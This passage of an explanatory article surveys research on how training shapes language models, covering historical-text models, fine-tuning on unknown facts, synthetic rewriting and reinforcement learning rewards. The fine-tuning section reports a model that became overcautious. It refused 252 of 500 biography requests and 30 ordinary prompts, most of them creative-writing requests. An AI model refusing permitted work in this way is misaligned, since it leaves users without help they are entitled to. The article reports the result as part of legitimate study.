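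The low rating of 2.0 is the best indication of what talkie could do before any modern model was involved. Most of the visible improvement came from a stage in which Claude judged its answers. The last stage added conversations in which Claude took half the turns. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's feedback made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in the style of numbered-list articles on the modern web.

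Later text also got into the pretraining data. The team filtered out documents with signs of a later date, but old books can have modern introductions, and library records can give the wrong year. The 7-billion-parameter version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the larger one has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. This matters less here than in experiments on predicting the future, where it matters a lot, because a modern preface could expose talkie to facts about Roosevelt but is unlikely to contain chatbot transcripts.

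### Talkie and its modern twin

To measure the effect of changing the training text, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same architecture and amount of compute on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. Talkie performed similarly to this model on tests of language understanding and numeracy but did worse overall, especially on knowledge. Removing questions about things that didn't exist in 1930 cut the gap roughly in half.

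Poor scans may account for some of the rest, because the software that turned photographed pages into text made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, the team found that models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The subject matter of pre-1931 writing therefore can't explain all of Talkie's weaker results.

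The style of the test questions also matters. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested talkie's base model on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed questions on modern topics, then had Claude rewrite the rest in older English. After the rewriting, the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie's barely changed, from 51.2% to 52.3%. Much of the modern model's lead apparently came from its familiarity with the language of the original questions.

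Levine and colleagues also tested historical models on Python, a programming language that appeared about sixty years after the models' training texts end. Each prompt included several example functions, and each model had 100 tries at each problem. The historical models did far worse than modern ones, though their results improved slowly with more training compute. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, talkie received a function that encoded text by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

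That solution suggests some understanding of inverse operations, which a model could have learned from old mathematics. But the examples in the prompt supplied nearly all the Python. For tasks that depend on modern knowledge, instructions and a few examples were a poor substitute for pretraining on the material.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In mid-September their project page still described it as a future release.

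### Using less help from modern models

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, making about two and a half passes through it. For fine-tuning, they built each answer from a historical passage and allowed only words from that passage, plus common function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke this rule.

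Claude wrote the instructions for a first set of about 1,000 examples. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write instructions for given answers and used it to produce a second set of 287,860 examples. A modern model filtered both sets, so it had some influence on which examples were kept, but it added no modern vocabulary to the answers.

The team compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, another historical model, which its developer had fine-tuned on answers freely written by a modern model. On 376 AlpacaEval requests suitable for a historical model, TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons after training on the small set and 42.0% after training on the large one. The result is less impressive because TypewriterLM had more than twice as many parameters. Still, answers copied or assembled from old books were nearly as useful for training as the modern model's answers.

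Fine-tuning also made the models much better at answering questions about history. Luo and colleagues gave them short descriptions of events from before the models' cutoff dates and asked what had happened and when. The table shows how often a model added correct information, and how often it also gave the right year.

| Model | Correct information | Correct information and year |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 8.8% | 2.9% |
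| Talkie, after post-training | 53.3% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, about 1,000 examples | 20.5% | 3.6% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 20.3% | 6.2% |

Talkie's gain is hard to interpret because it could have learned some of the facts from encyclopedias or from Claude during post-training. But a thousand examples could hardly have taught TypewriterLM many of the events, so most of its gain probably came from knowledge it already had. The much larger set helped only with dates. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, and chatbot transcripts in pretraining are an unlikely explanation here.

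The historical models did poorly on precise instructions. On 263 suitable prompts from IFEval, talkie followed 22.6% of the instructions under strict scoring, and GPT-1900 followed 15.4%. Even the random network that Vergara-Browne and colleagues fine-tuned scored higher on the full benchmark. That network was fine-tuned on similar prompts, so the comparison isn't exact, but the historical models may be passing many of the checks by accident.

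Talkie and TypewriterLM learned to hold a conversation and answer open-ended requests without modern web pages or chatbot transcripts in their pretraining, so the ability to match a request with a suitable answer can apparently come from much older text. Neither they nor FineInstructions show that a small amount of text is enough. Even the smaller FineInstructions run processed 92 billion tokens in total, about twice as many as Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning set contains. The only networks here that learned to follow instructions without billions of tokens were the agents in simulated worlds, whose commands used a few dozen words.

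## Can fine-tuning teach facts that pretraining did not?

TypewriterLM's improvement on history questions suggests that a model can store facts without being able to retrieve them when asked. Training a model to *state* a fact is different from both storing and retrieving it, because a developer can fine-tune the model to answer "Punta Gorda" when asked for the capital of Toledo District, whether or not it has stored anything about the place.

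Fine-tuning can add facts, so the common rule that it can't is false if taken literally. But a few thousand questions and answers are a poor way to add them, and can make a model give more false answers about other things.

### Stored but out of reach

A language model may know where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction.

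GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't retrieve 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model couldn't retrieve directly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) also found that models did 6.9% worse on factual questions when forced to skip their reasoning. The gap between storage and retrieval is partly due to the definitions, because a fact counted as stored after one success but as retrievable only after four. Still, a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model never learned the fact.

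### A hundred thousand invented people

When a model is trained on web text, it's hard to tell whether a correct answer comes from an article about the subject or from a similar question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the employer determined the city where the person worked. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

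Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models from scratch on biographies of a group of people. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?", and tested them on the same questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the pretraining biographies.

| Biographies used in pretraining | Correct answers about held-out people |
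|---|---|
| One per person, details in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording, same order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences, shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wording, shuffled | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model got 33% of the birth dates right but averaged only about 5% on the other details, even though it had memorised the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where a detail began, it predicted the first token of that detail more than 99% of the time. A model with 682 million parameters still failed even after 1,350 passes through the biographies, whatever fine-tuning settings Allen-Zhu and Li tried.

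To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the employer classifier was right only about 2% of the time when it read the state just after the person's name, but almost every time just before the employer appeared. The model had apparently tied the employer to the details that came before it, roughly as "born on October 2, 1996, and studied at MIT, so works at Meta". A question supplies only the name, without the details the model needs to recall the employer. The model did better on birth dates because they always came straight after the name.

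When the details are shuffled, only the name reliably comes before the employer, so the model can't rely on a fixed sequence of earlier details to predict it. In the model trained on five varied, shuffled biographies, the classifiers could identify all six details almost perfectly as soon as the name had appeared. Fine-tuning then only had to teach the model to use those details in an answer.

Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one biography. This may help explain why ordinary models can answer questions about obscure subjects, since the web describes famous people in many different ways.

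### Putting questions into pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on biographies and questions together from the start, again with questions about only half of the people. Even when each person had only one biography, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly. It first learned facts from the questions and answers, and only later learned to find the same kinds of facts in biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers.

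They recommend that developers rewrite rare but important documents in several ways before pretraining, which a small model can do, and include some question data in pretraining instead of saving it all for fine-tuning. However, about 80% of the entries in their mixture were questions, far more than is normal. The models were also trained only on biographies and questions, so a model pretrained on ordinary text might be better able to use a fact it has seen in only one wording.

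*Recycling the Web* (2025) provides more realistic evidence for rewriting. Adding rewritten web pages to the pretraining data of a 7-billion-parameter model raised its average score on tests of world knowledge from 51.3% to 54.3%. The rewriting may have improved the text in other ways, so this result supports the advice only weakly.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

In the biography experiments, the models had already seen every fact they had to retrieve. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens when fine-tuning includes facts the model doesn't know. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, with ten different prompts. For each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, then sorted the facts into four groups:

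- Highly known (24% of facts): the most probable answer was right with every prompt.
- Maybe known (23%): it was right with some prompts.
- Weakly known (17%): it was always wrong, but some of the random samples were right.
- Unknown (36%): no answer was ever right.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. The model did best after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and its test accuracy had fallen.

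The fall was close to linear. If $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of examples of each kind that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

When half of the training examples are unknown, this formula predicts that learning them lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data, but by less than half as much. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

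Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoids most of this damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

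The earlier study tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. It learned 94.6% of the unknown facts, while its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When the unknown facts were left out of training, that accuracy ended at 95.8%.

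So fine-tuning can teach a model thousands of new answers, but the 94.6% measures accuracy on the same questions the model was trained on. Given the biography experiments, we can't assume that it could also retrieve those facts when asked differently.

### Why old facts suffer

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know teaches it to give answers that have no basis in what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model had never seen either kind, so a general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy equally in both cases. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with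 the codes.

Their explanation is that similar names have similar internal representations. Suppose the model represents Bergadena by the vector $k_{\text{Bergadena}}$ and Milan by $k_{\text{Milan}}$. In a simplified model of memory, learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score for "Greece" in a question about Milan by an amount proportional to

$$\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}}, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle,$$

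which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Enough such changes can push "Greece" above "Italy". When Kaplan and colleagues replaced parts of the realistic names with pieces of code, the damage shrank in step with the overlap.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) also found that training on new facts quickly corrupts old ones. They studied small models trained on invented biographies and traced the damage to the layers that store associations between people and their details.

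Some of this forgetting is avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. The model's score on old facts then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and it learned the new facts almost as well. Ordinary instruction tuning does less damage than teaching new facts. After standard fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples, the model scored 2.6 points below the base model on known facts. With the penalty, it scored 3.1 points above the base model.

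### Learning to guess

Fine-tuning on facts that appeared in pretraining can still make a model less accurate if it stored those facts poorly. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, point out that a model can often answer a question about someone's occupation plausibly by saying "actor", without using the person's name. If the model can't recall the fact, fine-tuning reinforces this shortcut, and the model learns to attend more to the type of question than to the person. It may then answer "actor" even for people whose occupations it has stored.

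To test this on real models, Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of three sets of questions. Training on the better-known half gave results 7% better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 6% and 4% better on two sets of questions about people, places and works. It also matched training on the whole dataset. They conclude that well-known facts can be better training data even for a model that will be asked about obscure ones.

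But the best-known facts aren't necessarily the best ones to train on. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on "maybe known" facts gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for "highly known" facts. The two findings are compatible, because the better-known half of a dataset probably includes many facts that the model gets right only some of the time.

Instruction data written by people also contains facts that a given model doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, broke the answers in about 3,500 conversations into individual claims and checked whether the base model Qwen3-4B could recall each one. It could recall about 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge. They then rewrote the answers to leave out the claims it couldn't recall, and fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers.

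When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original answers refused 4 times, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of its claims. The model trained on the rewritten answers refused 252 times, and Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported ones also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. The second model was too cautious in places, refusing 30 of the 541 IFEval prompts, most of which were requests for creative writing.

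The refusals in the rewritten data could have caused the change by themselves. Becker and colleagues therefore ran another comparison in which every training set had the same number of refusals and only the share of known claims varied.

| Known claims in training | Refusals on 500 biographies | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

A training set in which half the claims were unknown to the model did almost as badly as one in which all were. This suggests a habit of guessing much more strongly than the damage to real place names did. The two results don't conflict, because Kaplan and colleagues counted facts that a model used to get right, while many of the false biography claims probably concern things it never knew.

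### Adding facts with rewritten documents

Researchers get the best results for new facts by taking Allen-Zhu and Li's advice to vary the wording and applying it after pretraining. They turn a small set of documents into a much larger set of synthetic text and train the model to predict it, usually with some ordinary pretraining data mixed in. They call this *continued pretraining*.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, and then write new text following each suggestion. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on this text and tested it on 3,449 hard questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia.

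| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 65.9% |

Each synthetic dataset had about 4 billion words, or more than a million words per test question. The generated questions covered slightly more of the answers than the Active Reading text, so coverage can't explain why they worked less well. Lin and colleagues think variety made the difference, as it did with the biographies. But Llama was almost certainly pretrained on Wikipedia, so some of the improvement may come from better access to facts it had already stored.

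Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, compared two ways of giving a model information from 265 long stories (about 1.75 million tokens). One was training on generated questions and rewritten stories. The other was *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches the stories and puts relevant passages into the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on up to 700 million generated tokens, about 400 times the original text, scored 4.4% higher, in relative terms, than the model with retrieval. The researchers estimated that a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as much text as the original to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times as much.

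The questions and the rewritten stories seem to teach different things. When Han and colleagues combined the rewritten stories with questions about medical records, the model learned more about the stories than from the rewritten stories alone. Questions about the stories themselves helped even more. Practice at answering questions apparently improves retrieval even when the questions are about something else.

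*Continually self-improving AI* reports that another method also needed a similarly large amount of training text. The method writes new text about how the people and things in a document relate to each other, and it expanded 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many. Training on this text gave 80% of the improvement the model would have got from having the documents available while answering. Training on simple rephrasings of the documents soon stopped producing further improvement.

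Han and colleagues' experiment used 700 million tokens, fewer than the 3.4 billion in Olmo 3 Instruct's fine-tuning set. The usual distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can learn new facts. The number of different ways each fact is stated in the training text matters more.

Teaching a model a large body of knowledge takes much more compute. When Lin and colleagues added more Wikipedia articles to their training data, accuracy on the original questions fell sharply. They recovered it by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining data. Their final model, WikiExpert, trained on 8 trillion tokens, half of them generated from Wikipedia, which is more than Olmo 3 7B's entire pretraining. Its score on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, close to the 24.9% of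 DeepSeek-V3, a model more than 80 times its size.

### Reinforcement learning and recall

Reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own answers, so it should be much better at improving retrieval than at adding facts. Yang, Zang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) with three instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer factual questions without reasoning first and were rewarded only for correct answers. The team removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training.

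On three of the four sets of questions, accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to where it started. On Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into Google, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. With ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers instead, it was 29.5%.

To see which errors reinforcement learning had fixed, Yang and colleagues counted how often the right answer to each question the original model got wrong appeared in 128 random samples. Training fixed about 52% of the errors when the right answer appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% when it appeared at least 65 times. Even when the right answer never appeared, training fixed between 6% and 13%.

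The last result doesn't necessarily show new knowledge, because a model that gives the right answer 1% of the time has a 28% chance of missing it in all 128 samples. The models also hadn't seen these facts during reinforcement learning, so they could hardly have learned them there. With 256 tries per question, the original models found nearly as many correct answers as the trained ones. Reinforcement learning had mostly made answers that the models could already produce occasionally appear on the first try.

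The training failed on SimpleQA, where the models rarely answered correctly beforehand. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. WikiExpert, which started from a model of the same size and family, more than tripled its score on the same benchmark by training on trillions of tokens of additional text.

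## Why must a model sometimes succeed before rewards can train it?

Reinforcement learning mostly improved recall of facts that a model could already sometimes produce. The same limit applies to skills, because there is nothing to reinforce if none of the model's own answers earns a reward.

### Comparing answers within a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), and the method described earlier for Olmo 3 is a variant of it. Both compare the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the average for its group of $G$ answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). GRPO then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's *advantage*:

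$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the model towards an answer, or away from it if the advantage is negative.

Two methods keep the model from changing too fast. *Clipping* removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction, say 20%, since the model generated the answer. The other is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

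If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If four are right, each right answer's advantage is 1 and each wrong answer's is −1. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. As with Olmo 3, though, every advantage is zero if the eight answers are all wrong or all right.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which every group of answers failed because the task was far beyond the base model, so the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The suggested fix was to start with an easier task and to check before training whether groups contain both right and wrong answers.

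### The odds of a first success

The simple pass@k formula also gives the chance that a training group of $G$ answers contains at least one success, $1 - (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate of a single answer. With eight answers, a success rate of 3.52% gives at least one success in about 25% of groups, and a rate of 0.48% gives at least one in about 4%. Using 64 answers would raise that 4% to 27%, but generating them would take eight times as much compute.

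Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting success rate matters in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to produce the line from *Forrest Gump* about life and a box of chocolates. A model received no reward unless its answer contained the whole sentence. The third column below assumes groups of eight, the size the team used in another experiment.

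| Model | Success rate before training | Groups of eight with a success | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 25% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 4% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 2% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | almost none | 0.00% |

The largest model did worst, so size didn't make up for a missing sentence. These models differ in other ways too, but the team also changed the starting rate within each model. Fine-tuning on film quotes raised Qwen3-8B's rate to 42.8%, and reinforcement learning then took it to 100%. Qwen2-7B's rate fell to zero after fine-tuning and stayed there after reinforcement learning.

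Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved quickly. The formula helps explain this, because each success raises $p$, which makes further successes more common. At a rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight contain a success. Clay and colleagues count the Qwen3-1.7B run as a failure, but its success rate had risen twentyfold to 10%, so a longer run might have raised it much further. Unlike a rate of zero, which prevents learning, a low starting rate may only delay it.

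Developers can avoid spending updates on groups that provide no signal. *DAPO* (2025) discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) notes that such groups also make the combined update more sensitive to noise. However, filtering doesn't produce successes. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that the expected number of answers needed to get at least one success and one failure is

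$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

That comes to about 28 answers at a rate of 3.52% and 208 at 0.48%. As $p$ approaches zero, the number grows without limit.

### Coverage and prediction loss

A success rate is easy to measure for one task, but pretraining has to prepare a model for many tasks at once. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a more general measure. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a source of good answers, such as an expert, gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and let $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability for the same answer. The *coverage profile* is

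$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where the request is drawn at random and the answer comes from the expert. It is the share of the expert's answers that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the expert does, so lower is better. Suppose the expert gives an answer with probability 0.2 and the model gives it with probability 0.001. The ratio is 200, so the answer counts as missing for $N = 100$ but not for $N = 1{,}000$.

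Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a scorer picks the best. They say the link with reinforcement learning is less well understood, although some form of coverage is probably necessary there too.

Prediction loss is a less reliable guide. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss is the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$, whereas coverage depends on how often that ratio is very large. Consider two invented models:

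- Model A gives every good answer a fifth of the expert's probability and spends the rest on rambling. Its excess loss is $\log 5$, or about 1.6, and its $\text{Cov}_{100}$ is zero.
- Model B matches the expert on 95% of answers but makes the other 5% a thousand times less likely. Its excess loss is only about 0.35, but its $\text{Cov}_{100}$ is 5%.

Model B predicts text better, but it almost never produces some of the good answers. Model A rambles most of the time, but it produces every good answer often enough for rewards to reinforce that answer.

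Loss over a whole answer also adds up token by token, so a long answer can have a high loss even if the model is only slightly wrong at each step. If one answer in 10,000 never appears in the training data and the model gives it a probability of zero, the average loss becomes infinite because it includes $\log(1/0)$, while the coverage profile gets worse by only 0.0001.

When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the loss kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success when a model had many tries. Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for ordinary text, because the true probability $\pi$ is unknown. Developers can measure loss directly, which is one reason they rely on it.

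The main theorem is more encouraging for pretraining. Under its assumptions, training a model to predict text improves coverage faster than one would expect from the loss, and without the same penalty for long answers. But the model can only gain coverage that the data already has. If the pretraining text contains practically no good answers to a task, Chen and colleagues see little hope that training on it will make the model likely to produce them.

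### The cost of searching for a hidden answer

A cleverer algorithm might search for good answers instead of waiting for the model to write one. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on how much this can help. They describe the base model's coverage with a single number,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)},$$

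where $\pi^\star$ is the best model that training could produce while paying a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the best model gives an answer with probability 0.5 and the base model gives it with probability one in a million, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least 500,000.

Their proof uses a task with one hidden good answer that the base model rarely writes. An algorithm can draw roughly $C_{\text{cov}}$ answers from the base model until the hidden one turns up. It can also try different parameter settings until one makes the answer likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In the simplest case, any algorithm that doesn't collect rewards for a large share of all possible answers needs at least about

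$$\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

samples. Here $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

The limit applies to computing time. Even when coverage is poor, an algorithm can manage with few reward labels by choosing which answers to check. This helps if a person has to grade each answer, but the developer still has to generate all those samples. The proof covers only a simplified model, roughly equivalent to training just the last layer of a network, so it doesn't give sample counts for a real network.

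*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) finds a similar barrier in a similar simplified model. If the base model writes the correct answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of rewards needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the answer's length. Checking each token as the model writes it removes the exponential growth.

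A combination lock shows why. If a lock has ten dials of ten digits each and opens only when every digit is right, finding the combination can take up to ten billion tries. If each dial also clicks at the right digit, it takes at most a hundred.

### Partial credit on one maths problem

Clay and colleagues tried the equivalent of clicking dials on a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers $x$ and $y$ between −100 and 100 satisfy

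$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0.$$

The left side factors into $(3x + 2y)(4x - 3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both are zero at (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

An all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for the answer 117 and 0 for anything else. For partial credit, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each attempt for five steps, including setting up the factorisation, applying the limits on $x$ and $y$, and subtracting the repeated pair. Later steps earned more, and all five earned 0.6. The answer 118, which comes from forgetting the repeated pair, also earned 0.6. Attempts lost points for going in circles or not using the required answer format.

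| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| After fine-tuning towards the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| After fine-tuning away from the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the all-or-nothing reward, an attempt that found the factors but miscounted the pairs scored the same as nonsense. Partial credit gave that attempt a higher score, so the model could improve one step at a time. Clay and colleagues conclude that all-or-nothing rewards cause the limits often blamed on reinforcement learning itself.

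But whoever wrote this reward had already solved the problem, and used the solution to write the list of steps, the correct answer and the most tempting mistake. The reward therefore supplied a lot of knowledge about which partial attempts were on the right track. Unlike a worked example, it didn't show the model the solution, so the model had to write every step itself. On a problem nobody has solved, a developer couldn't write such a detailed list.

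The model was also trained and tested on the same problem, so the 92.2% doesn't show that it got better at other problems. Clay and colleagues report that its solutions took new routes, which is evidence against simple copying, but a model rewarded for writing 117 could also just learn the number. The model could already solve this problem about once in 25 attempts, so the experiment shows that partial credit can make a rare success common, but not that it can teach a new ability.

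The model that started at zero is the harder test. Its average reward under partial credit rose to about 0.6, the most an attempt could earn without the right answer. It had apparently relearned most of the steps, but it never wrote 117, the answer that fine-tuning had suppressed.

Partial credit for the film quote gave similar results. The reward depended on how many single-character changes would turn the model's answer into the target, so it contained information about the whole sentence. Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the all-or-nothing reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%. Qwen3-8B still never produced the quote. Clay and colleagues say that a good enough reward can teach behaviour that has almost no probability in the base model, but in their experiments every model that started at 0.00% also ended at 0.00%.

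### Partial credit without a known solution

Other methods estimate the value of each step automatically. VinePPO, for example, has the model finish an answer several times from just before a step and several times from just after it. If more of the attempts succeed after the step, the step gets credit. This method doesn't need a list of correct steps, but some attempts must succeed.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested VinePPO and two related methods on a puzzle that required no outside knowledge. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct received a list of connections in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten points each, and had to write the path from the centre to a given end point. It never succeeded. All three methods could train the model on a network with three short branches, which it initially solved about 20% of the time, but with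 each method it still scored zero on the large network. Because no attempt succeeded there, VinePPO's estimate was zero before and after every step.

One of the methods can use a different model to estimate the value of steps. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this with two models that solved about 65% and 85% of the large networks, so many steps earned some credit. The model in training still failed, and its answers often collapsed into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the helper models worked too differently from the one they were guiding.

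Without any change to the basic algorithm, the model learned to solve the large puzzles too when half the training puzzles were easier ones with five branches of five points. The easier puzzles had to require the right skill, though. When they had only two branches, the model learned to try two and stop. When the branches were very short, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Mixing all the sizes together also worked, so a developer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty in advance.

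The agents in simulated worlds needed similar lessons of increasing difficulty. The model still had to succeed before it could learn, but it could succeed on a related problem. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one small model on one kind of puzzle, and easier versions may be harder to find for a real task.

### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards can improve a model's performance even though they don't favour good answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

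Random rewards avoid the problem of groups in which every answer fails. If a coin toss decides the reward for each of eight answers, all eight rewards match less than 1% of the time, so nearly every group produces an update. On average, though, these updates favour no answer over any other, so the improvement must depend on something in the model or the training method. When Shao and colleagues set the chance of a reward to zero, the model did not change, as expected, because identical rewards produce no update.

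One clue was that, before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in about 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After the training, more than 90% of answers contained code. Other ways of encouraging code, such as asking for it in the prompt, also raised the score.

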